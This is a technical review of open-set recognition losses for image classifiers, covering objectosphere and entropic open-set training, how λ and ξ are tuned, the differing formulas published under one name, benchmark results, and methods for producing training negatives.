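The extra penalty adds two settings, λ and ξ, that the entropic open-set loss does not need. Dhamija and colleagues recommend choosing them by "cross-class calibration", which means training with some of the negative classes, perhaps half, and testing on the others. In the digit example, a developer could train with the letters a to m as negatives and measure how well the network rejects n to z. The developer would repeat this for several pairs of settings, keep the best pair, and could then train a final network with all the letters.

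Held-out negative classes are an imperfect stand-in for unknown classes. The letters n to z share pen strokes, image size and background with the training letters, so a setting that works for them may not be best for Devanagari or photographs. Each pair of settings also requires its own training run.

The reviewers of the paper by Dhamija and colleagues noticed this drawback. One wrote that the results favoured the new losses over ordinary softmax training, "given the added complexity and proper tuning" of λ. The same reviewer asked why the paper introduced a new curve when standard measures existed, and was satisfied by the reply. Another asked for a test inside a real object detector, which the published paper did not include, though its introduction relies heavily on object detection as a motivation. *Fast and Automatic Object Registration for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Manufacturing*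 (2022) later described a variant of the loss for object detectors, intended to reduce false detections of unknown objects. The remaining reviewer objected mostly to the name "agnostophobia". None of the three questioned how far Theorem 2 applies to a trained network.

Van den Bergh and colleagues found no recommended values for λ and ξ in the 2018 paper, so they searched for their own. They tried every combination of λ = 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 with ξ = 10, 20 and 30, and kept the one with the highest AUOSCR on validation data. Their three large tests use photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into a thousand classes, and range from P1, where negatives look unlike the known classes, to P3, where they look very similar. They selected λ = 0.001 for all three tests, with ξ = 30 for P1, 20 for P2 and 10 for P3.

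In ten small tests with CIFAR photographs, the search selected λ = 0.01 seven times and 0.001 three times, and ξ = 10 in all but one. Many of these values lie at the edge of the search range, so better ones may exist outside it. The drop in ξ from P1 to P3 might mean that a high floor does harm when negatives resemble known classes, but each test provides only one selected value, and the three tests also contain different known classes.

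Vareto and colleagues used a much lower floor, ξ = 1, with λ = 0.01. These settings gave their best results on one set of face photographs and also worked on two others. On one of those two, the features of test faces had lengths well above 1. If the training faces had similar lengths, the penalty was zero for most known examples, and in practice the loss added only a mild pull toward the origin for negatives.

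### One name, several formulas

Published values of ξ are hard to reuse because papers and code libraries use the name "objectosphere loss" for different formulas. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.objectosphere* follows the 2018 definition, which subtracts the feature length from ξ, replaces negative results with zero and then squares the result. *Open-Set Recognition*, from the documentation of the machine-learning library Ludwig, describes penalties on the length of the logit vector instead of the feature vector. Van den Bergh and colleagues print a formula with the square in a different place.

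| Version | Length measured | Penalty if known | Penalty if negative | Values of ξ and λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhamija and colleagues | Features | λ × max(ξ − length, 0)² | λ × length² | None recommended |
| Vareto and colleagues | Features | λ × max(ξ − length, 0)² | λ × length² | 1 and 0.01 |
| pytorch-ood | Features | λ × max(ξ − length, 0)² | λ × length² | 1 and 1 (defaults) |
| Van den Bergh and colleagues, as printed | Features | λ × max(ξ − length², 0) | λ × length² | 10 to 30 and 0.001 or 0.01 |
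| Ludwig | Logits | max(ξ − length, 0)² | 0.1 × length² | 10 (default); 0.1 on negatives only |

The printed 2026 formula compares ξ with the squared length, so the floor is the square root of ξ. With ξ = 10 and λ = 0.01, the penalty stops at a length of 3.2, and the known example of length 4 that has a penalty of 0.36 under the 2018 formula has none. At length 1, the 2018 penalty pushes a known example outward with a gradient of 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the printed version. The printed version's gradient shrinks to zero as the features do, so it would do almost nothing to lengthen known features that are already very short.

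The formula printed by Van den Bergh and colleagues may contain a misprint. They call ξ the lower bound for the feature magnitude of known examples, which is true of the 2018 formula but not of theirs. Anyone reusing their values should check the released code first, because ξ = 30 sets a minimum magnitude of 30 in the 2018 formula and about 5.5 in theirs.

Ludwig departs further from the original. Its documentation gives a term for negatives that maximizes entropy directly, which barely corrects confident mistakes. The penalty on logits makes up for this, since at the logits (10, 0, 0) it pushes the first logit down with a gradient of 2. Penalizing logits also helps if the final layer has biases, because logits of zero give uniform probabilities with or without them. But the penalty does nothing to shorten a feature vector such as (0, 0, 10), whose logits are already zero.

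A floor of 10 on logits is not comparable with a floor of 10 on features, because logits also depend on the lengths of the weight vectors. If those lengths are 0.3, a feature vector of length 10 cannot produce any logit above 3. *Axial Sphere Loss* (Vareto and Schwartz, 2025) also penalizes the length of the logit vector, but does not square it. The penalty then pushes a negative's logits toward zero with the same strength at every length, instead of weakening as they approach zero.

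pytorch-ood also changes the scaled score. It multiplies the maximum softmax score by the length of the logits, although its loss penalizes the length of the features. The logits (4, 2, 0) and (−6, −8, −10) give the same probabilities, but their lengths are 4.5 and 14.1, so the second input gets a score about three times as high. The library's version does avoid the problem with the feature vector (0, 0, 20), which produces zero logits and so gets a score of zero.

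Even with identical formulas, a value of ξ means little without the value of λ. If a network makes all its features ten times as long and its final weights a tenth as large, the logits and J_E do not change. Vareto and colleagues point out that smaller final weights can offset a larger ξ in this way. The objectosphere penalty on the longer features also stays the same if ξ becomes ten times as large and λ a hundredth as large. For example, a known input with a feature vector of length 4 gets a penalty of 0.36 when ξ = 10 and λ = 0.01, as does one with a feature vector of length 0.4 when ξ = 1 and λ = 1.

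This rescaling does not change λξ², the penalty on a known example with zero features. This penalty equals 1 for pytorch-ood's defaults and also for ξ = 10 with λ = 0.01, so the two settings are nearly equivalent despite the tenfold difference in ξ. It is only 0.01 in the face experiments of Vareto and colleagues, although they use ξ = 1, as pytorch-ood does. The code package *openloss*, which includes both 2018 losses and the maximal entropy loss of Vareto and colleagues, lists a default floor of 10 and no setting for λ.

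The equivalence is only approximate in real training. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each update, favours solutions with small final weights and long features. Dhamija and colleagues also warn that ξ can affect the learning rate, the size of each training step. A developer who changes the library, the width of the feature layer or the weight decay therefore has reason to search for λ and ξ again, together.

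## Tests on handwritten characters and small photographs

Dhamija and colleagues tested the two losses on a network for digits with two feature dimensions and on one for photographs with 1,024. On digits, networks trained with either loss rejected unknown inputs far better than networks that used a softmax threshold or an extra class. On photographs the results were mixed, and the entropic open-set loss sometimes did worse than training without negatives.

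### Digits with two feature dimensions

The digit network, LeNet++, learned the ten classes of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Handwritten letters from NIST, the US standards agency, served as negatives. The unknown inputs were 10,032 Devanagari characters, 18,724 NotMNIST images of the letters A to J in many typefaces, and 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. NotMNIST repeats letters used as negatives, so it tests a change of style more than a change of class.

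Dhamija and colleagues compared the two losses with an extra-class classifier and with a classifier trained using plain cross-entropy and no letters. The table gives CCR in percent at four FPR values, using the maximum softmax score for rejection.

| Unknown inputs | Training | FPR 0.0001 | FPR 0.001 | FPR 0.01 | FPR 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | Cross-entropy | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 90.1 |
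| | Extra class | 0.0 | 44.0 | 75.3 | 93.1 |
| | Entropic open-set | 71.4 | 87.5 | 95.8 | 97.9 |
| | Objectosphere | 73.5 | 91.1 | 96.6 | 97.9 |
| NotMNIST | Cross-entropy | 0.0 | 34.0 | 49.5 | 82.9 |
| | Extra class | 38.1 | 71.8 | 90.7 | 96.2 |
| | Entropic open-set | 42.0 | 85.8 | 95.2 | 97.8 |
| | Objectosphere | 51.2 | 89.7 | 95.6 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 76.8 | 86.2 | 92.9 | 96.4 |
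| | Extra class | 82.3 | 95.5 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| | Entropic open-set | 97.3 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| | Objectosphere | 96.6 | 97.4 | 97.9 | 97.9 |

On Devanagari, all four networks recognise at least 90% of the digits at an FPR of 0.1. At 0.001, where only ten of the characters are accepted, the figures are 0% for cross-entropy, 44% for the extra class, 87% for the entropic open-set loss and 91% for the objectosphere loss. The 0% is probably because more than ten characters had a score that rounds to 1, so any threshold strict enough to reject them also rejected every digit. The figures in the 0.0001 column are less reliable because a single Devanagari character sets the threshold.

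The advantage of the objectosphere loss over the entropic loss is much less certain. It is about four percentage points on Devanagari and NotMNIST at an FPR of 0.001, and on photographs the entropic loss does better. Dhamija and colleagues report that the entropic loss did as well or better with some random starting weights, and they suspect the narrow feature layer is responsible. Their table doesn't show how much the results varied over repeated runs.

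That layer also puts the extra class at a disadvantage. Neighboring weight vectors are only about 33 degrees apart on average when eleven of them lie in a plane, so the letters must fit into a wedge between two digits. In a wide feature space, all eleven vectors can be about 96 degrees apart. The 2018 digit test therefore exaggerates how much worse an extra class is likely to be in an ordinary network.

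The feature lengths and output entropies from the same test show what the length penalty changed. Both are averages over test images, and the lengths are given with standard deviations.

| Training | Length, digits | Length, Devanagari | Entropy, digits | Entropy, Devanagari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.9 ± 27.5 | 32.3 ± 18.5 | 0.015 | 0.318 |
| Entropic open-set | 50.1 ± 17.4 | 1.5 ± 2.5 | 0.050 | 1.984 |
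| Objectosphere | 76.8 ± 28.6 | 2.2 ± 4.7 | 0.056 | 2.031 |

Dhamija and colleagues conclude that the objectosphere loss separates the two groups best. The gap between their average feature lengths widened from 48.6 under the entropic loss to 74.6, but only because the digits' features grew longer.

The spreads also increased. The gap divided by the typical spread (the root mean square of the two standard deviations) is 2.7 for cross-entropy, 3.9 for the entropic loss and 3.6 for the objectosphere loss. By this measure, the penalty made the separation slightly worse. This doesn't contradict the small gain on Devanagari, because CCR at a low FPR depends on the few highest-scoring characters, which averages and spreads describe poorly. But it makes that gain hard to attribute to better-separated lengths.

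### CIFAR-10 with 1,024 feature dimensions

For the second test, Dhamija and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The 100 classes of CIFAR-100 form 20 broader groups called superclasses. Half of these supplied negatives for training, and the other half supplied 4,500 unknown images for the test. A second unknown set consisted of 26,032 images of house numbers from SVHN.

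The table again gives CCR in percent. "Scaled" means the objectosphere network used the softmax score multiplied by feature length. The CIFAR-100 set is too small for an FPR of 0.0001, which would be less than one image.

| Unknown inputs | Training | FPR 0.0001 | FPR 0.001 | FPR 0.01 | FPR 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Cross-entropy | 19.2 | 29.5 | 46.0 | 64.7 |
| | Extra class | 20.1 | 30.2 | 48.0 | 69.8 |
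| | Entropic open-set | 10.7 | 23.4 | 42.8 | 62.1 |
| | Objectosphere | 18.6 | 33.9 | 50.7 | 68.9 |
| | Objectosphere, scaled | 25.5 | 39.0 | 54.5 | 70.1 |
| CIFAR-100, other half | Cross-entropy | – | 7.1 | 23.4 | 51.4 |
| | Extra class | – | 16.0 | 34.3 | 60.5 |
| | Entropic open-set | – | 17.8 | 35.0 | 58.6 |
| | Objectosphere | – | 18.7 | 36.0 | 63.5 |
| | Objectosphere, scaled | – | 25.8 | 43.3 | 66.5 |

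On SVHN, the entropic open-set loss did worse than cross-entropy at all four FPRs. The objectosphere loss with the ordinary softmax score did better, but it fell behind the extra-class method at the lowest and highest FPRs. It led at all four FPRs only with the scaled score. On the unseen half of CIFAR-100, all three methods that used negatives clearly beat cross-entropy and performed similarly to one another. Before scaling, their CCRs at an FPR of 0.001 were between 16% and 19%.

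Dhamija and colleagues take the success of the scaled score as a sign that low feature magnitude matters for unknown inputs. But they report that score only for the objectosphere network, and multiplying by feature length might have helped the cross-entropy or extra-class network just as much. The table therefore doesn't show whether the improvement comes from the loss or from the score.

The number of feature dimensions may explain the weak entropic results. Unlike the digit network, the ResNet-18 can produce uniform probabilities from long feature vectors, so the entropic loss leaves much of their length uncontrolled. The penalty controls this length, which the scaled score then uses. This explanation fits the pattern in the table, but the published table of feature lengths covers only the digit network, so it doesn't show whether negatives in the ResNet-18 kept long features.

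The two experiments also differ in their images, architecture and negatives, and any of these could matter. The CIFAR-100 negatives helped little on SVHN even with an extra class, which raised CCR at an FPR of 0.001 by less than one point. Dhamija and colleagues found the choice of negatives important.

Results from outlier exposure also count against blaming the width of the feature layer alone. Hendrycks and colleagues applied the same uniform-probability term to wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, with negatives from the huge and varied web collection 80 Million Tiny Images. Average AUROC over several unfamiliar test sets rose from 89.3% to 97.8%. Those networks have far more feature dimensions than classes, and the term worked well without any penalty on feature length. AUROC is an easy measure to score well on, and their training schedule was different and their negatives far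 broader, but a wide feature layer evidently doesn't prevent the uniform target from helping.

### Repeated trials on CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50

Van den Bergh and colleagues report repeated trials with spreads, which the 2018 tables lack. They used CIFAR+N, in which each trial draws four known classes from CIFAR-10 and N unknown classes from CIFAR-100, with N equal to 10 or 50. *SphOR* (2025) lists this test under "legacy" benchmarks. The usual version has no negatives, so van den Bergh and colleagues drew another N classes from the rest of CIFAR-100 to serve as negatives in training. They trained a small convolutional network from scratch for 100 passes through the data and averaged the results over five random choices of classes.

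They did not run the entropic open-set loss itself, so outlier exposure, which gives negatives a lower weight, serves as a proxy for it. The results for CIFAR+50 again use the maximum softmax score and are given in percent, with standard deviations over the five trials.

| Training | CCR at FPR 0.001 | CCR at FPR 0.01 | CCR at FPR 0.1 | AUOSCR | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 31.9 ± 3.7 | 54.2 ± 3.9 | 79.4 ± 1.6 | 90.4 ± 0.7 | 97.1 ± 0.7 |
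| Extra class | 65.4 ± 4.4 | 83.8 ± 2.9 | 93.8 ± 0.9 | 96.3 ± 0.4 | 97.7 ± 0.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 66.7 ± 7.6 | 83.5 ± 3.4 | 94.0 ± 1.1 | 96.2 ± 0.3 | 97.6 ± 0.4 |
| Objectosphere | 70.2 ± 8.2 | 85.1 ± 2.5 | 94.0 ± 1.1 | 96.2 ± 0.4 | 97.4 ± 0.5 |

Using negatives makes a large difference with all three methods, roughly doubling CCR at an FPR of 0.001. AUOSCR cannot exceed plain accuracy, and the gap between them shows how much performance is lost by confusing unknown inputs with known ones. This gap is 6.7 points for cross-entropy and between 1.2 and 1.4 points for the three methods with negatives. At a threshold chosen on validation data, negatives raise the share of all test images that the system handles correctly from 84.4% to between 93.4% and 93.9%. Plain accuracy on the original task is also slightly higher with negatives.

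The three methods are much harder to tell apart, with AUOSCRs that differ by a tenth of a point. The objectosphere loss has the highest CCR at an FPR of 0.001, ahead of outlier exposure by 3.5 points and of the extra class by 4.8, but its spread is 8.2 points. Part of that spread arises because the classes change between trials and some are harder than others, so comparing the methods trial by trial might distinguish them better than the published averages do. The objectosphere loss also benefited from a search for λ and ξ in every trial, while the extra class has no such settings.

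Results on CIFAR+10 are similar but noisier. AUOSCR rises from 92.2% with cross-entropy to 95.5% with the extra class and 95.6% with outlier exposure. At an FPR of 0.001, CCR is 40.5% for cross-entropy, 58.1% for the extra class, 57.4% for outlier exposure and 65.5% for the objectosphere loss, with spreads of 13 to 18 points. The ten unknown classes come from CIFAR-100, which has 100 test images per class, so this FPR means accepting one of 1,000 unknown images. At an FPR of 0.1, the three methods that use negatives have CCRs of about 93%, within a point of one another.

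Van den Bergh and colleagues write that the additional negatives in CIFAR+50 improve AUOSCR by over two points. Their figures show an improvement that large only in the gain over cross-entropy, which grows from 3.3 to 5.9 points for the extra class and from 3.4 to 5.8 for outlier exposure. The gain grows mostly because cross-entropy falls by 1.8 points on the new set of unknown classes, while the scores of the other two methods rise by less than one point.

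Earlier results on the same class splits roughly indicate what is possible without real negatives. The splits come from *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a method that learns a point in feature space for each known class to represent everything outside that class. On CIFAR+50, the method raised AUOSCR from 88.5% to 91.6%, and adding artificial negatives made by a second network during training raised it to 92.9%.

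Van den Bergh and colleagues retrained the version without artificial negatives. With the maximum softmax score, it reached 90.6%, almost the same as cross-entropy. Chen and colleagues had instead scored inputs by their distance from these points, which is closer to using the largest logit. With the largest logit as the score, the 2026 networks reach 92.7% for the 2021 method and 92.5% for cross-entropy, so much of the method's original advantage may have come from the score. Training with real negatives still gives results more than three percentage points above all these figures.

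### The separate effect of feature length

Outlier exposure and the objectosphere loss tied on CIFAR+N, which suggests that the explicit length penalty is unnecessary there. The argument from dimensions predicts that the penalty should have helped, because with four known classes the uniform target constrains only three directions in feature space. The two methods also weight the negatives differently, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the penalty's effect. Length may still matter, since the uniform-probability term already tends to shorten the features of negatives.

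The extra class's success is harder to explain by feature length, because it does just as well with a loss that rewards long features for negatives. But networks trained with it still give unfamiliar inputs shorter features than known ones, so length differs in all of the networks that succeed. Neither van den Bergh and colleagues nor Dhamija and colleagues trained a network with the length penalty alone, without the uniform target, which would have tested the explanation more directly.

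The largest logit grows with feature length, whereas softmax discards whatever part of that length raises all the logits equally. On CIFAR+50, switching the rejection score from softmax to the largest logit raises AUOSCR for cross-entropy from 90.4% to 92.5% but leaves it at 96.2% for the objectosphere network, whose CCR at an FPR of 0.001 rises only from 70.2% to 70.4%. In the 2018 photograph test, the scaled score raised the objectosphere network's CCR on CIFAR-100 by seven points at the same FPR. The largest logit and the scaled score are not identical, so this evidence is indirect, but it is a reason not to expect scaling to help every network as much as it did in the 2018 test.

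Feature length matters for which known classes a network recognises. Van den Bergh and colleagues compared each known class's average feature length with its CCR at the chosen threshold. On CIFAR+N, only outlier exposure and the objectosphere loss showed a statistically significant positive relation, with length accounting for up to 80% of the variation in CCR. That percentage is uncertain because the regressions cover just four known classes from one trial, scored in several ways. The system also tends to reject known classes with short features by mistake, which the same study found to be a serious problem on harder data.

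A network can respond strongly to a letter in its early layers and still produce a zero feature vector if its last layers combine those responses so that they cancel. In *Suppressing the Extraction of Features from Unknown Samples* (2023), a bachelor's thesis supervised by Günther, a co-author of the 2018 paper, Bösch tried to extend that paper's approach by preventing this cancellation. Bösch removed the usual feature layer in some networks and allowed only non-negative features, with hard limits or penalties to keep the final weights positive. Some of these changes suppressed the response to unknown inputs, but the networks with lower magnitudes were no better at open-set classification.

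## Which negatives help, and how to obtain them

Every method that trains on negatives assumes that what the network learns from a few unwanted classes carries over to all the others. For the extra-class classifier, Dhamija and colleagues state the assumption that if the network gives the extra class a probability near 1 for every training negative, it will also give that class a higher probability than any known class for every unknown input. Their own losses depend on a similar assumption, that if the network gives training negatives uniform probabilities, it will also give unknown inputs a low maximum softmax score.

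As an argument, the assumption runs as follows:

1. Training makes the network respond weakly to the negatives.
2. To do so, the network relies on some features that separate the negatives from the known classes.
3. Unknown classes resemble the negatives in those features.
4. The network therefore responds weakly to unknown classes as well.

The training loss measures only the first step, which can fail when negatives look too much like known classes. The second step does not determine which features the network uses, and a large enough network could memorize its negatives. The third is the weakest because it concerns classes nobody has collected examples of. When it fails, the network may still reject some unknown inputs, since ordinary training already produces weaker responses to many of them. But training on negatives can also make the network worse at rejecting them, as the entropic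 open-set loss did on house numbers in the 2018 photograph test.

### Letters, photographs and easy cues

The 2018 digit network trained with letters as negatives also rejected CIFAR photographs. Dhamija and colleagues report that a digit network trained with CIFAR photographs as negatives was not robust to letters, but they give no figures for this result. They attribute it to photographs being distinctly different from digits, whereas letters share many attributes with digits. They compare this with the known value of "hard negatives", examples that are difficult for a network to distinguish from the class it is learning.

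MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background, while photographs fill the frame with texture. If the negatives are photographs, a network can separate them from digits by the background alone, without using the shape of the strokes. Letters also have a black background, so nothing in this training discourages a confident answer for them. If the negatives are letters, the background doesn't distinguish them from digits, so the network has to use stroke shape. A photograph of a truck has no digit-shaped strokes, so stroke shape distinguishes it from digits too.

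This account isn't conclusive. A network trained with letters as negatives could learn to detect letter shapes and reject only inputs that contain them, so it would accept photographs. The 2018 results suggest that the network learned something closer to what a digit looks like.

Lee and colleagues had found another asymmetry a year earlier. They set a threshold that accepted 95% of known images and measured the share of unfamiliar images it rejected.

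| Known classes | Negatives | Unfamiliar images | Rejected, cross-entropy | Rejected, uniform target added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 49.0% | 100.0% |
| | | LSUN (scenes) | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| | | Gaussian noise | 56.1% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | Tiny ImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% |
| | | LSUN (scenes) | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| | | Gaussian noise | 2.8% | 3.3% |

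The CIFAR-10 network learned to reject 99.8% of house numbers, but this did not help it reject other unfamiliar inputs. One possible explanation is that a network learns to recognise either the known classes or the negatives, whichever are easier to describe. House numbers are a narrow category, so a network trained to classify them, with varied photographs as negatives, can learn to recognise house numbers and reject everything else, including noise that looks nothing like a photograph. When house numbers are the negatives, the same shortcut teaches the network to reject only house numbers.

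Factors other than closeness to the known classes therefore matter, and photographs can sometimes help a classifier reject letters. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with web photographs as negatives and tested it on letters from street scenes. At a threshold that caught 95% of the letters, the share of house numbers flagged by mistake fell from 6.4% to 0.1%. House numbers are also colour photographs, so the classifier could not use a black background to tell them from the negatives. The web collection is also far more varied than CIFAR-10 and may include some lettering. Either difference could explain why this test succeeded and the 2018 one failed.

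Bisgin and colleagues cite the 2018 finding as evidence that unrelated negatives do not help, so they chose negatives similar to the known classes for their ImageNet tests. One pair of datasets is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and very similar negatives can weaken the response to known classes.

### Large collections of real images

Outlier exposure, which uses a uniform target, takes its negatives from downloaded datasets. For classifiers of small images, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, minus the pictures that also appear in CIFAR. For Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and Places365, a collection of scenes, they used a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, minus the images in the standard thousand-class version. Average AUROC over several unfamiliar test sets rose from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100, from 64.9% to 92.2% for Tiny ImageNet and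 from 66.5% to 90.6% for Places365.

The number of images mattered less than their variety. Most of the fine-tuning runs used only about 1% of the 80 million images, and a fixed set of 50,000 did almost as well. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from 10, 30 or 50 classes of CIFAR-100. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) for detecting outliers was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes barely helped. When the datasets were swapped, outliers from the ten classes of CIFAR-10 hardly improved a CIFAR-100 classifier, although the two datasets look alike.

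Negatives also helped less when the classifier could recognize them by an obvious cue. Adding random noise to known images is an easy way to make negatives, but the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything new. In the text experiments, outliers worked better after processing that made them more like the known text. For one character-level model, this meant converting the outlier text to lower case and deleting characters that never appeared in the known text. Otherwise the model could have identified an outlier from a single capital letter.

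When Hendrycks and colleagues gave the hardest outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest anomalies but became slightly worse on noise. A mixture of near and distant negatives is therefore safer than either alone.

These results are also partly due to the breadth of the collections. The test images were new, but a web collection of 80 million pictures probably contains many similar scenes and textures. The tests on natural photographs therefore required less transfer than tests on truly absent classes would. Emojis are a better check, and in that test the share of house numbers flagged by mistake fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. A hospital or factory may have no comparable collection of images close to its own, and this lack is the usual reason for making negatives artificially.

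### Generated examples near the boundary

Lee and colleagues use a two-dimensional example to argue for generating negatives. They drew two known classes from bell-shaped distributions and trained a small network with 100 negatives scattered over a square 100 units wide. The network was still overconfident near the known classes. When the 100 negatives came from a square 40 units wide, and so were about six times as dense, the network was confident only where there were known examples and gave near-uniform probabilities across the rest of the larger square. Filling the larger square with enough negatives should also work, but a small colour photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and no dataset can fill a space that large.

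They therefore trained a generator to produce negatives close to the known classes, using only known examples as real data. It belongs to a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Training alternates between three updates:

- The discriminator learns to separate known images from generated ones.
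- The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator takes for real but to which the classifier gives nearly uniform probabilities.
- The classifier learns the known classes as usual and learns to give generated images uniform probabilities.

The generator's two aims conflict, since realistic images tend to look like a known class and images with uniform probabilities tend not to. The compromise should lie near the edge of the known data. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, generated negatives raised the share of LSUN scenes rejected from 14.0% to 39.1% when 95% of known images were accepted, whereas using house numbers as negatives lowered it to 10.5%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Lee and colleagues tuned the settings on images from each test collection.

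*Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) disputes that the generator covers the whole boundary of the known data. In the original two-dimensional demonstration, the classifier had already trained on negatives near the known data, so it could guide the generator there. When the two networks trained together from the start, the generated points covered only part of the boundary, even after much tuning. The loss does not reward the generator for spreading its points along the boundary.

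Hendrycks and colleagues compared generated and real negatives using Lee and colleagues' code with its default settings and a single network for all test sets. On CIFAR-10, average AUROC was 88.1% without negatives and 89.6% with generated ones. Fine-tuning the second network on real web images raised the average to 97.2%. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 67.2%, 69.3% and 77.9%. Varied real images are therefore the better choice when they are available.

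### Counterfactual images

Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018), in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, start from a real image and alter it until a classifier no longer recognises it. They first train an ordinary classifier and an encoder–decoder network on the known classes. The encoder E turns an image into a short list of numbers z, and the decoder G turns such a list back into an image. For a training image x, gradient descent then looks for the z that minimizes

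||z − E(x)||² + log[1 + exp(l_1) + … + exp(l_C)]

where l_1 to l_C are the classifier's logits for the decoded image G(z). The first term keeps the result close to the original. The second is small only if all the logits are low, and the 1 inside the logarithm plays the same role as Matan's constant with α = 0.

The search looks for images with weak evidence for every class, rather than equal evidence for several. The logits (4, 4, 4) give uniform probabilities after softmax, but the second term is 5.10 there, compared with 4.16 at (4, 2, 0) and 0.003 at (−6, −8, −10).

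Neal and colleagues made 6,400 such images, labelled them all as an extra class and trained a new classifier, starting from the old one's weights. With six known classes, AUROC rose from 88.6% to 91.0% on SVHN but only from 67.7% to 69.9% on CIFAR-10, where the spread over five trials was 3.8 points. These gains may not come entirely from the added images, because the scoring also changed. Their score is the extra class's probability minus the largest known-class probability, while the baseline uses the maximum softmax score.

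### Mixtures of known examples

*Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (Zhou, Ye and Zhan, 2021) introduces PROSER, which creates negatives without a generator. It runs two training images from different known classes through the first part of a trained network and takes a weighted average of the outputs. The rest of the network processes this average as if it came from a single image, and the loss trains the network to assign it to an extra class. Zhou and colleagues average these outputs rather than the pixels because a pixel average might resemble a third known class.

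PROSER also trains the extra output to have the second-largest logit on known images, after the correct class. The extra output then acts as a threshold that varies from input to input. On CIFAR-100 with 15 known classes, the mixtures and the second-largest rule each improved on a plain network, and combining them did best.

Zhou and colleagues write that they discard pairs from the same class. Bisgin and colleagues, who reimplemented the method, report that the original code did not check for this. With six equally common known classes, about one random pair in six would share a class, and the loss would train the network to reject a blend of two cats, for example. The published results may therefore understate how well correctly chosen mixtures work.

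### Confusing samples

Chen and colleagues added a generator to their method, which learns one point in feature space for each known class. The generator is trained to fool a discriminator, as in Lee and colleagues' method, but its second objective is to produce images whose features are equally distant from all these points. The classifier is trained to maximize the entropy of the probabilities computed from those distances. This pushes the probabilities toward uniform, but maximizing the entropy directly corrects confident mistakes only weakly.

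Generated images also interfered with training. Many networks use batch normalization, which rescales features by their average and spread over the current group of training images. Mixing real and generated images in one group distorts both statistics. Chen and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 with images of house numbers, setting it to accept 95% of known images. It rejected 53.8% of the house numbers when trained without generated images, but only 44.7% when trained with them under shared normalization. Normalizing the generated images separately and adding a training step on known images alone raised this to 79.1%. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, which is much closer to CIFAR-10, the full procedure raised the rejection rate only from 47.0% to 48.5%.

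*OSSAR* (2024), which applies the same base method to recognising activities in robot-assisted surgery, leaves out such samples because useful ones proved hard to generate from surgical data.

### How much the artificial negatives contribute

The last three methods share several benchmarks. In each, some classes of a dataset are known, and the unknown classes are either the rest of that dataset or classes from CIFAR-100. The table gives published AUROC in percent.

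| Method | Artificial negatives | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | None | 67.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 57.7 |
| Neal and colleagues | Counterfactual images | 69.9 | 83.8 | 82.7 | 58.6 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mixtures | 89.1 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 69.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | None | 90.1 | 96.5 | 94.3 | 76.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Confusing samples | 91.0 | 97.1 | 95.1 | 78.2 |

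PROSER's reported 21-point gain over the softmax threshold on CIFAR-10 is measured against an out-of-date baseline, which Zhou and colleagues copied from earlier papers. Chen and colleagues retrained a plain cross-entropy network and got an AUOSCR of 83.8% on CIFAR-10. AUROC can never be lower than AUOSCR, so the retrained baseline's AUROC is at least as high, and PROSER's lead over it is at most about five points if the class splits are comparable. Chen and colleagues' network without any negatives also beats PROSER on three of the four benchmarks.

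The two rows for Chen and colleagues isolate the effect of artificial negatives better than any other pair in the table, and the gain there is 0.6 to 2.0 points. This is worth having if no real negatives exist, but much of the progress in the table came from other changes to training.

Neither counterfactual images nor mixtures have a uniform target in these experiments, so the results are only indirect evidence about the two 2018 losses. A developer could easily use either type of example as negatives in the entropic open-set loss. Bisgin and colleagues suggest that this might help, but they used only real negatives with that loss.

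### Recent methods

Newer work often criticizes outlier exposure for depending on finding suitable images. *GOOD* (2025) steers a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, toward regions outside the known classes. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) compares simpler ways to obtain outliers from a text-to-image model by altering the numerical representation of a class name. With 100 ImageNet classes, random noise, learned noise and blends of two class names all gave false positive rates of 41% or 42%.

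Many of these methods also use a different target. *SASep* (2025) builds unfamiliar 3D shapes from the less distinctive parts of known objects, then assigns most of the probability to an extra class and a little to the classes that supplied the parts. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) belongs to a line of methods that create outliers in feature space and train a separate decision between known inputs and outliers.

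*AOE* (2026) argues that pushing every outlier toward equal probabilities flattens the differences between logits too much, and it adjusts the outliers' labels instead. If that is right, better negatives alone will not fix every weakness of the entropic open-set loss.

### Estimating transfer with held-out classes

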